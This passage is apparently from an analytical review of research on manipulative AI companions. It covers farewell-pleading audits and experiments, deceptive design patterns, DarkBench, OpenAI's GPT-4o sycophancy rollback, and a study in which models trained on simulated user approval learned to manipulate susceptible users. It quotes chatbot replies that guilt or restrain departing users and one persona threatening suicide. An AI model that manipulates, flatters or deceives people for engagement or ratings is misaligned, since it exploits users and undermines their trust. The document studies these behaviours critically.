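PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies, at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish had none. The widely quoted figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. Both figures average across apps rather than users, so they don't show how often a typical user gets a manipulative reply.

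The 2025 paper reports this result carelessly. Its abstract describes "1,200 real farewells", although no real user was leaving, and its closing discussion raises the share to "nearly half". The most recent summary, in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), gives the share as "over one-third". That wording is better, provided readers know that it excludes the one app that produced no manipulative farewells.

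Each conversation had lasted only four exchanges, so the pleas cannot have grown out of a long relationship. De Freitas and colleagues infer that they are part of the apps' default behaviour. This is convincing for Replika, where each test began with a fresh profile on an app built around a single companion. It is less convincing for PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, where the researchers picked popular characters at random. Character.AI advertises characters that its users create, and if a character's creator described him as a possessive vampire, he might grab the user's arm on any app that followed the description.

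### What happens after the goodbye

To test whether such replies keep people chatting, which an audit cannot show, De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants then had to choose one of three farewells to send. Jessie's reply was either neutral or one of five manipulative messages, assigned at random. Participants could then leave by pressing a button or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

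The first two columns of figures below come from this experiment. The last two come from a later experiment, in which other people only read the exchange and rated their reactions on 100-point scales.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 | 17 |
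| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 43 | 17 |
| Coercive restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 | 37 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 60 | 20 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 48 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 70 | 31 |

All five manipulative replies significantly increased the time people stayed, the messages they sent and the words they wrote. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) repeats the headline claim that use after the goodbye rose by up to 14 times. This figure is for messages in the fear-of-missing-out group, which sent an average of 3.37 more than the neutral group's 0.23. The ratio is so large because the neutral group sent so few messages (an average of 0.23 means that at least three-quarters of them sent none). In absolute terms, the most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

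Some newer American laws ban guilt-inducing farewells, but "I exist solely for you", the reply that most obviously appeals to guilt, prolonged the chats least.

The biggest weakness of the experiment is its neutral reply, which wished the participant "a calm and peaceful day" and left nothing to answer, whereas a manipulative reply such as "I want to say one more thing" practically requires an answer. A harmless question, such as what the participant was having for dinner, might also have drawn a message or two. Because no group received such a question, the experiment cannot separate the effect of manipulation from ordinary turn-taking.

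Participants also said goodbye because the program prompted them to, whereas Ruth wanted to go to bed. This difference matters less because many participants behaved like people trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they were going.

A second experiment, with 1,160 people in a nationally representative sample, compared the fear-of-missing-out reply with a neutral one after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The manipulative reply worked equally well after both lengths of chat. So it doesn't need much of a relationship to work, but chats this short can't show much about what a long relationship would add. According to Harvard Gazette, an earlier study by De Freitas found that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. A plea might affect them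 more than it affects someone who met Jessie 15 minutes ago, or they might have learned to ignore it.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the first experiment, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt when they read the reply. The researchers then used mediation analysis to test whether a reply changed a feeling and whether people who felt it more strongly stayed longer or wrote more.

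Curiosity partly explained why the fear-of-missing-out reply increased all three measures of use. Anger partly explained the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not the extra time, which suggests that people sent short retorts. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. The lack of guilt is unsurprising after 15 minutes with an unfamiliar persona, but someone who has talked to the same persona for a year may feel guilty.

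A mediation analysis is only partly experimental, because the feelings were not assigned at random. The second experiment provides clearer evidence. After the longer chat, the fear-of-missing-out reply raised average curiosity from 52 to 68 points but left enjoyment about the same (57 compared with 58). It would be hard for a company to argue from these figures that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves more.

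Jessie's "one more thing" was a fixed line, and the model had to compose what that thing was after the participant asked. A company could argue that there is nothing wrong with curiosity, which also keeps people reading novels, but a novelist who ends a chapter on a secret usually has a secret to reveal. On Klenk's account of manipulation as careless influence, the line is a fairly clear case, because whoever chose it had no idea whether the participant would have a reason to stay.

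The conversations also suggest that politeness, which the ratings did not capture, was a cause. Of the conversations the researchers read, 43% contained a polite reply, 31% showed curiosity and 15% were hostile. One participant, whose persona had just tried to restrain them, offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Politeness was more common than curiosity in every group except the one promised a secret, but it was not among the four feelings in the analysis, so its share of the effect is unknown.

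According to the August 2026 summary from the HBS AI Institute, curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation when they sense an intention to manipulate, a finding that is not in the 2025 paper. Recognising the tactic may therefore offer some protection. Duolingo's streak, by contrast, worked better once the company had explained it.

### What the tactics cost the company

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange from a fictional app called Companiona and said how they would react. Replies using coercive restraint or emotional neglect made them significantly more inclined to stop using the app, warn others about it and hold the company legally responsible. Pressure to respond had only the first two effects. The fear-of-missing-out reply did not differ from a neutral "Okay. That's all for now" on any of these measures, although readers rated it as more manipulative.

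So the reply that kept people longest had no measurable downside. A company running A/B tests on minutes of use and cancellations would probably drop the persona that grabs people by the arm and keep the one that has something to tell them. Complaints would also be a poor guide for a regulator, because most would be about the cruder tactics.

The experiment recorded participants' reactions to a few lines of text and could not test whether they would actually delete an app. A user who gets a "one more thing" message every night may tire of it or stop noticing it.

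The three experiments had 3,458 participants after exclusions, somewhat more than the 3,300 in the abstract. The researchers recruited and paid the participants, all American adults, and followed none of them beyond a single session. The experiments did not measure sleep, spending, mood or compulsive use. They are good evidence that one message can delay a departure by a minute or so, but they did not test the effects of receiving such messages for a year.

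### Interviews about longer relationships

Interviews give some idea of how companions behave in longer relationships. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Ten of the relationships were ongoing. Thirteen participants also shared chat excerpts in response to prompts about moments such as a bedtime conversation. Some had used companion apps and others general chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude.

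When one woman told her Replika she was going to delete the app, its farewell made her "second-guess everything". Another participant's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, however often she swore she did. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) traces companions' appeals to be looked after back to the Tamagotchi, a toy pet that needed its owner's care.

In the most alarming case, a Character.AI persona threatened suicide when a participant tried to break up with it. Another user had based the persona on a mentally ill man in a book the participant had not read. The company supplied the model and the app but may not have written anything that called for the threat.

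Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are "designed to hold onto their users". Their interviews show that some users feel held, but not that the companions were designed to have this effect. The interviews also cannot show how common an experience is, because the participants were sixteen volunteers, a few of whom had posted publicly about their relationships. Participants chose which parts of their chats to share.

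Retelling can also change a story. One participant's romance with Claude began when it thanked "my human partner" in a note it added to an essay. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, an earlier workshop paper by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, contains what seems to be the same story, but there the note thanks "my human romantic partner". Without the word "romantic", Claude could have been thanking a collaborator rather than making a romantic advance.

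Both papers use the term relationship-based deceptive patterns for interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. The workshop paper draws on the interviews, on the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and on test conversations with Character.AI personas. Hiniker and colleagues describe seven types:

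- baiting users into arguments;
- isolating them from other people;
- manufacturing intimacy;
- coaxing them endlessly to continue;
- asking them for care;
- validating them excessively;
- gaslighting, or making them doubt their own thoughts.

The idea improves on a list of farewell tactics because it covers what happens before anyone tries to leave. Its weak point is the phrase about interests, since the same message can help one user and waste another's time. ChatGPT's offer of more ways to cook potatoes, which counts as coaxing, is an example. The category of isolation is also broad enough to include a persona that says "I'm here to listen". One of the companions in the interviews said much the same thing while encouraging its user to go out and meet people.

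Hiniker and colleagues also suggest how each pattern could earn money, though much of this is conjecture. The best evidence comes from a user who said that arguments with her companion quickly used up her free messages, after which she had to pay for more. A company with that pricing earns more when its personas argue with users, whether or not anyone planned it.

### Counting dark patterns in five apps

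Rauh and colleagues examined companion apps rather than their users. They started with more than 130 apps and chose the five with the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let people customise a character. In November 2025, a researcher followed a script on each app to sign up, explore the free features, and then buy and cancel a subscription. The researcher also stayed away for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what the app would send. Two people independently annotated the recordings of the later rounds.

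They recorded 276 dark patterns. Of these, 87 involved missing, unclear or false information, and 100 involved the way an app presented choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". The other 89 fitted neither group. Replika had 50 in the first two groups combined, and the other apps each had 31 to 37. They also recorded 171 cases of anthropomorphism, in which an app presented a character as having human traits such as hunger, a past or a job.

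These totals are hard to compare because annotators can find more patterns in an app with more screens, and a small "X" counts as much as a plea not to leave. Annotators also disagreed about 12% of the patterns in the open-ended group, often over when ordinary marketing becomes a dark pattern.

The researchers tested one departure by telling each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply." Replika's and Linky's asked for a reason. HiWaifu's made a mildly guilt-inducing remark and walked away, and Paradot's sent a picture of itself with a blank expression. Rauh and colleagues acknowledge that one message per app shows only that such replies occur.

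### Testing models directly

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that researchers give to many models so that they can compare the answers. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, wrote one for dark patterns. It has 660 prompts in six categories:

- brand bias, or favouring the developer's own products;
- user retention, or fostering a sense of friendship;
- sycophancy, which here means reinforcing a user's false beliefs;
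- anthropomorphism;
- harmful content;
- "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text while rewriting it.

The researchers wrote some prompts by hand and had language models produce more in the same style. They gave each prompt once to each of 14 models, which produced 9,240 answers. Three of those models then judged whether each answer, including their own, contained a dark pattern, and people checked a sample of 1,680.

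On average, the judges found that 48% of answers showed the pattern the prompt was meant to elicit. Model averages ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sycophancy was the rarest pattern, at 13%, and user retention was among the most common, at 77%.

The prompts make that 77% less damning than it sounds. In one, a person who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to writes, "i could really use a friend right now". The judges had to decide whether the answer tried to foster a sense of friendship that might lead to more use. Almost any warm reply could qualify, and a model could get a perfect score by being cold. The prompts in this category ask for company, so they don't test what a model does when someone wants to leave.

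The scores also depend on the judging. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate for user retention is 41% in the main results but 12% in a second set of scores in the appendix. Kran and colleagues tested models without the hidden instructions that companies add to their products, so the results may not describe any app. All 14 models are now well out of date.

Newer tests use longer conversations. Rauh and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Ibrahim and others, which measured anthropomorphic behaviour over several turns and found that design choices influence it. The Harvard audit is still the better model for testing farewells, because it tested finished apps in conversation and included a goodbye. Researchers could repeat it with each new version of an app and add long chat histories to see whether the pleas to stay get stronger.

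### A taxonomy, and the question of intent

The broadest list of dark patterns comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) draws on earlier research on websites, games and other technology to list 37 patterns that could apply to chatbots. It sorts them into five groups: exploiting data and memory, misleading users, reducing autonomy to raise engagement, creating a false social connection, and pushing people to spend.

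Joshi and colleagues say they have no evidence that companies use one of the 37 patterns, targeting users when they are vulnerable. Other patterns come with examples. ChatGPT has ended answers with teasers about what it could reveal next, and its reminder to take a break had a prominent button for continuing and a faint one for stopping. Replika has offered a reward for logging in every day for a week, which is closer to Ruth's streak than anything Rauh and colleagues described.

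The report also misstates one of the Harvard figures. Replies that accused users of emotional neglect were 21% of the manipulative replies, or about 8% of all replies from the five apps, but the report gives them as 21% "of the responses".

Joshi and colleagues are most useful on intent. A designer has to place a button, but a model may generate a plea that nobody asked for. Otis might beg Ruth to stay because the company's hidden instructions tell him to, because training rewarded longer conversations, or because the model learned from fiction in which lovers protest at parting. An audit would record the same sentence in each case, and an experiment would find the same effect. De Freitas and colleagues likewise leave open how the behaviour arises.

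The difference between Flourish and PolyBuzz suggests that companies have some control over whether their chatbots plead with departing users. It doesn't prove that PolyBuzz wanted the pleas, since the company may have done nothing to prevent them. The company's instructions, training objectives and A/B tests would be much better evidence of intent. An investigator with access could also run the same character with and without the hidden instructions to see whether removing them stops the pleas.

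It is easier to establish what a company knew than what it intended. The companies behind the five apps have been able to read the results for their own products since 2025. Under a legal test based on knowledge, any of them that still allows such pleas will find it hard to argue that they are accidental.

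## Generated replies as rewards, and how they differ from fixed items

A plea to stay can only work when someone is leaving. For most of the evening, Ruth keeps typing because she wants to see Otis's next reply, and some replies please her far more than others. A reply that makes her laugh or praises her is an output-based reward, meaning a reward made of content that a model generates on the spot. Critics often compare chatbots to slot machines because users cannot know in advance how good a reply will be. But a reply differs from a prize in ways that limit what a legal rule can do about it, and there is little evidence that unpredictability keeps people chatting.

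### A list, a catalogue and a model

A chatbot generates its reply when the user asks for it, whereas a loot box selects from a list set by its designer and a feed selects from existing posts by other people.

| | Item from a written list | Post from a catalogue | Generated reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A hero in Genshin Impact | A video on TikTok | A message from Otis |
| Who sets the odds | The designer, item by item | The recommender system, within what people have posted | Nobody directly: they depend on training, hidden instructions, the user's message and chance |
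| Whether the company can publish the odds | Yes, exactly | Only as measured rates | Only as measured rates |
| Who judges the value | Mostly the designer, who decides which items are rare | The viewer | The user |
| Whether the reward adapts to the user | Usually only to the number of failed draws | Yes, because the system picks different posts | Yes, because the model writes different content |
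| Whether it is the service the user came for | Usually not | Yes | Yes |

A loot box's 0.6% chance is set in the game's code, so a publisher can disclose it. The chance of a good reply can't be calculated until somebody defines "good", and one user may love a joke that bores another. A company can, however, measure how often its model produces a particular kind of reply. De Freitas and colleagues did this from outside the company and found that 59% of PolyBuzz's replies to a goodbye were manipulative. A regulator could require companies to publish such rates for a standard set of messages. The rates would be less precise than a game's odds (with 200 tests, the margin of error on that 59% is about seven percentage points either way), and they would go out of date with each new version of the model.

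Users also have a harder time showing that they lost out when the reward is a generated reply. A player who pays for 90 draws and gets the wrong hero can compare what the game advertised with what she received, but Ruth cannot show that a dull reply fell short of anything Nightjar promised.

Generated replies are more powerful rewards than either alternative because they adapt to the user. A feed can only choose from existing videos, so the saddest one it can show a sad teenager is the saddest in its catalogue. A model can mention a user's dog by name, bring up last week's quarrel with her sister, and change the subject when her answers get short.

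The last row of the table matters most for the law. Brazil can ban loot boxes in children's games because the games still work without them, but a chatbot can't work without replies. A rule for chatbots therefore has to restrict some quality of the replies, such as flattery, or regulate what surrounds them, such as their price and timing.

The timing of a generated reward is sometimes easy to separate from its content, as with Ruth's gifts. A model draws the pictures, but a rule written by Nightjar's designers sets when each one arrives. The company could publish that rule, and a legislature could ban it, without anyone having to judge the drawings.

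### The regenerate button

Many chatbots have a button that replaces the reply to a message with a new one. This button is the closest thing in a chatbot to a slot machine's lever. Suppose Ruth asks the chatbot Otis for a bedtime story about her dog and keeps pressing the button, hoping for a better version.

If the versions vary in quality independently, each of the first *n* is equally likely to be the best, so the newest has a 1/*n* chance of being the best so far. This holds for any spread of quality, as long as there are no ties. If quality also follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), one can calculate how good the best version is likely to be, which the table shows in standard deviations above the average reply.

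| Versions generated | Chance that the newest is the best so far | Expected quality of the best | Expected gain from the newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | – |
| 2 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 20% | 1.16 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.54 | 0.05 |

The second version adds more than ten times as much as the tenth, so Ruth has a good reason to stop after a few presses. In Lanternfall, the invented game with a 0.6% chance of a hero, a player's hundredth draw is worth as much as her first if the game offers no guarantee, so she has no such reason to stop.

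By comparison, the button's chance of producing an improvement starts far above 0.6% and drops below it only at the 167th version. The improvements also get smaller as they get rarer.

This contrast depends on what the user wants. If Ruth will accept only a story at least two standard deviations better than average, every version has the same 2.3% chance of satisfying her. She will need 44 versions on average, which puts her in much the same position as the Lanternfall player. Image generation often works this way because people know what they need. UX Tigers, a website on user experience, gives an example in which only one of several Midjourney images was usable, and compares entering a prompt to pulling a slot machine's handle.

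The 1/*n* rule gives the odds only before Ruth has read anything. If her first version happens to be two standard deviations above average, the second has a 2.3% chance of beating it, not 50%, so she has little reason to generate another.

Real replies aren't always independent, either. Ruth can rewrite her request or tell Otis what was wrong with the last story, and later versions may improve because she gets better at asking, whereas people don't get better at pulling a lever. But a company could charge for each press, or have a cheaper model write the first version so that people press more often. Users would struggle to detect the use of a cheaper model.

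A company could check its own logs for signs of compulsive use of the regenerate button. By the twentieth version of a reply, the chance of an improvement has fallen to 5%. Someone who regularly presses the button that many times, and says afterwards that it wasted their evening, may be using it compulsively.

### How approval turns into flattery

Because of how companies train models, flattery can become a reward in a chatbot without anyone deciding that it should, whereas a designer has to decide to put a rare hero in a game.

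In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and the company adjusts the model so that highly rated replies become more likely. Engineers call the rating a "reward", though it is a number used in training that the user never sees. It becomes linked to the reward a user gets from a pleasing reply when the rating depends on what users liked. Suppose 60% of users who share a poem give a thumbs-up to honest criticism, while 75% give one to "this is the best thing I've read all year". Training on those ratings makes such praise more common, whether or not the poems are any good.

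The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of improving them. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also traces the problem to the stage when companies use human feedback to make models helpful.

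#### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats also made the problem worse in some cases. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had acknowledged that the company "focused too much on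 short-term feedback".

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good before the release, but none of those it required for a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response and later called that decision "the wrong call".

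Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder, a technology news site summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. It also reports that the version, which staff called "HH", won the A/B tests because users came back more often. If that is right, OpenAI chose a model because it raised engagement, after staff had told the company how the model did so. The difference between these accounts would matter a great deal to a court applying a test based on what the company knew.

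The pressure continued after the rollback. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch. But in October 2025 it restored a warmer tone because users missed the friendliness of GPT-4o, and it was aiming for 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Giving people a friendlier chatbot when they openly ask for one is not manipulation in itself, but a thumbs-up for a friendly manner looks the same in the data as a thumbs-up for praising a user's bad plan.

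#### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on the approval of simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive the users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. Extra safety training and filtering by a second model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

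The users were simulated, and real people may be harder to fool or quicker to complain. The experiments show what training on approval can produce, but they don't show that any company's product does this. Still, the result about the 2% should worry anyone who relies on A/B tests. If manipulation raised those users' time from 30 minutes a day to 60, the average across all users would rise by only 36 seconds. An expert tester who was not susceptible would see nothing wrong.

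### Why people go back to a flatterer

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common flattery is and how it affects people. In tests of 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

That figure appears to be a gap in percentage points, which makes it larger than it sounds. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in 39% of cases, and the models did so in about 87%, a gap of 48 points. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49.

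The comparison on general advice is the fairest of the three. For the Reddit posts, the human endorsement rate is zero because the researchers chose posts that the community had condemned, so any model that ever disagreed with the community would look sycophantic.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or criticised them. After eight rounds, those with the flattering model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A company that picks its models by users' ratings or return visits would therefore tend to pick the flattering one.

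Participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This fits the account of manipulation as hidden influence better than most of Nightjar's features do, because people see the praise but do not recognise it as flattery. A label saying that an AI wrote the reply is unlikely to help much, since in another of the experiments the advice swayed people just as strongly when they believed an AI had written it as when they believed a person had.

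The experiments' main weakness is the lack of a neutral version. They compared approval with disapproval, so the 13% may partly measure how much people dislike criticism from a chatbot. The figure also comes from intentions people stated after one conversation, and nobody checked who came back.

In a longer study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults chatted with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers directly adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions "relationship-seeking", with more humour, simulated emotion and apparent interest in the user, and others cold and formal. Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but four points more engaging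 in the twentieth.

Ratings that companies collect from single conversations would therefore exaggerate how much people like a warm model in the long run. Kirk and colleagues also found that people liked moderate warmth most and that the strongest version put them off. Similarly, the crudest farewell tactics did the most damage to the company.

Although participants liked the model less, they became sadder about their conversations ending as the weeks passed, and this sadness rose more steeply with the relationship-seeking versions. At the end, people who had used those versions were also more interested in future AI companionship, by about six points. Kirk and colleagues note that research on addiction describes a similar pattern of wanting something more while liking it less. The evidence for it here is modest, because most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants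 were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been ordinary regret that something was ending.

### The slot-machine comparison

Generated replies don't have to be unpredictable to act as rewards. A persona that praises everything a user writes, for example, is predictable. If surprise makes rewards compelling, as research on reward prediction errors suggests, constant praise should become less compelling once the user expects it.

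The best-known argument that chatbots do work like slot machines comes from M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon. They examined the interfaces of eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Character.AI and Replika, and identified four features that could encourage addiction. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction*, summarises them:

- replies that vary unpredictably, which create uncertainty about the reward;
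- replies that appear word by word or fade in, much as a slot machine's graphics build anticipation;
- notifications that make a chatbot seem to want to talk;
- empathetic and agreeable replies.

Shen and Yoon based the link to addiction on earlier neuroscience and did not measure how any user behaved. Their argument is a reasonable hypothesis, but it too quickly treats unpredictable wording as unpredictable value. Someone who asks ChatGPT twice how long to boil an egg will probably get the same answer in different words, so the reward is the same both times. A slot machine also pays nothing on most spins, whereas most replies from a competent chatbot are of some use. The comparison holds only if replies vary in how much they please the user and that variation keeps the user in the chat longer.

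Showing a reply as it is generated also has a practical purpose, because language models produce text a piece at a time and the user would otherwise wait at a blank screen. It might still build anticipation, which a company could test by showing half its users each reply only when it is complete.

Shen's next study gives the slot-machine hypothesis surprisingly little support. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. They sorted the cases whose type they could determine into three groups:

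- escapist roleplay, in which people lose themselves in fictional worlds (125 cases);
- pseudosocial companionship, in which they become attached to a chatbot as if it were a person (86);
- epistemic rabbit holes, in which they cannot stop asking questions (13).

The researchers also recorded which features of the chatbots seemed to contribute. Across the three groups, the most common were customisation (32 cases), the limitless choice of topics, characters and chats (27), and agreeableness (18). Unpredictable replies are not among the nine features listed. Their absence is more informative than it would be in most studies, because the researchers drew on Shen and Yoon's paper when deciding what to look for.

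Shen and colleagues' central idea is the "AI Genie" phenomenon, the ability to get "exactly anything" one wants with minimal effort. This is almost the reverse of a slot machine, where gamblers keep playing because they usually don't win. The chatbot users described hardly ever being refused, and Shen and colleagues call the chatbots' positivity "predictable". One roleplayer had created so many stories that they were constantly thinking about how to continue them.

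People may not know what keeps them using a product, though. A gambler is more likely to talk about excitement or debts than about a variable-ratio schedule. One person in the study did blame the "variety of new responses" for ruining their attention span, which is close to the slot-machine idea. The posts also came from people who had chosen to write about addiction on Reddit, so the counts are weak evidence about users in general. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that the genie-like quality is "fuelling AI addiction", but personal accounts are only suggestive evidence of such a cause.

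The farewell experiments give mixed evidence on whether uncertain rewards hold people's attention. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that companion apps may hold people through emotional appeals without relying on "dopamine-driven rewards", though they did not measure dopamine or vary any schedule of rewards. But the farewell that kept people longest worked partly by making them curious, so uncertainty about a single message can evidently hold someone's attention. None of these studies varied uncertainty about the quality of every reply while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show whether it brings people back night after night.

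### An experiment that would settle it

Such an experiment is hard to design. The obvious method is to change the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters into its choice of words. But a lower temperature can also make replies duller or more accurate, so any difference in use might not be caused by unpredictability.

A better method would control quality directly. Suppose researchers build a chatbot for writing stories together, a popular use in which a weak reply does no harm. At each turn, the model writes a dozen candidate replies, and a second model, calibrated against participants' own ratings, scores them. The researchers randomly assign people to one of three versions for four weeks.

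| Version | What participants receive | Whether they can predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Replies of average quality every time | Yes |
| Patterned | An excellent reply every fifth time, with slightly weak ones in between | Yes, because a counter shows when the next excellent reply is due |
| Random | An excellent reply one time in five, at random, with slightly weak ones in between | No |

If an excellent reply is two standard deviations above average and a weak one is half a standard deviation below, the average quality is the same in all three versions. The patterned and random versions also contain the same mixture of replies, much as Ferster and Skinner's bird got food equally often per peck on its fixed and variable schedules. These two versions differ only in whether the user can predict when a good reply will come. Comparing the steady and patterned versions would show whether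 uneven quality matters even when people can predict it.

The number of messages would be misleading, because a weak reply often makes people ask again. The researchers should instead ask participants before each session how long they want to spend, record how far they go over, and ask the next day whether they wish they had stopped sooner. They should also ask how much participants enjoyed the session, because staying longer than planned for a good story is not a sign of manipulation.

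The trial would have to be large but feasible. If people's average daily overrun has a standard deviation of 15 minutes, researchers would need about 880 people per version, or roughly 2,650 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-minute difference between two versions. Kirk and colleagues ran a four-week trial with 2,028 people, and a company with millions of users could recruit enough quickly.

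If people with the random version overran more than those with the patterned one, enjoyed it no more and regretted it more often, the result would support the slot-machine comparison. A regulator could then reasonably restrict paid regeneration, or require a company to show that it does not make its replies uneven on purpose. If the two groups behaved alike, there would be little reason to apply rules about variable rewards to ordinary replies, although Ruth's randomly timed gifts would need their own test. Even then, the company could not claim that its chatbot was harmless, because a model that flattered everyone in every message would count as steady in this experiment, and people might still find it hard to leave.

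## Trials of reduced use, trials of chatbots and the dispute over addiction

Saying that you regret an evening online requires no sacrifice, so economists prefer to see what people will give up to avoid one. Someone who pays today to have an app lock itself tomorrow night evidently expects that she would otherwise use it longer than she now thinks she should.

### The digital addiction experiment

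In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) define addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means using something today makes a person use it more later. A self-control problem means a person uses something more than they would have chosen in advance.

To measure both, they recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and had them install an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They tested two treatments, each on a randomly chosen part of the group.

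The first was a bonus that paid participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, for 12 minutes less. Without habit formation, their use should have returned to its old level as soon as the payments stopped.

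The second treatment let people set a daily limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most participants could not override it on the spot. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 89% of participants did it, and 78% kept limits that constrained their use until the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to have the feature for three weeks.

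The experiment's best-known figure is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This estimate comes from a model because a limit on use should both stop a person from giving in that night and weaken the habit, making it easier to resist the next night.

The bonus results allow a rough estimate of how much habit adds. A cut of 56 minutes a day led to a cut of 19 minutes a day over the next three weeks and 12 over the three weeks after that. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, the later cuts would add up to 19 ÷ (1 − 12/19), or about 52 minutes, nearly as much as the original cut. A limit that directly removed 22 minutes a day would eventually remove about 22 × (1 + 52/56), or 42 minutes. Allcott and colleagues' full model gives 48 minutes, which is the 31% figure.

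By the same arithmetic, the effect of the limits should have grown from 22 minutes to about 37 by the fourth three-week period, but it declined slightly. People may have grown less motivated to keep strict limits, which would have hidden any growth. Allcott and colleagues also point out that most alternative assumptions produce an estimate above 31%. Still, a regulator could more safely rely on the 22 minutes, which the experiment measured, than on the 48, which is a projection.

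### Why a limit is better evidence than hours

Suppose two people each watch three hours of YouTube a night. One is retired, loves documentaries, and would refuse a lock that closes the app after an hour, because it could only stop her from doing what she wants. The other pays for the lock. Their logs look the same, but only the second has shown that she watches more than she plans to.

Participants differed in this way. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that about 42% did not want to change how long they spent on their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. In the model, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

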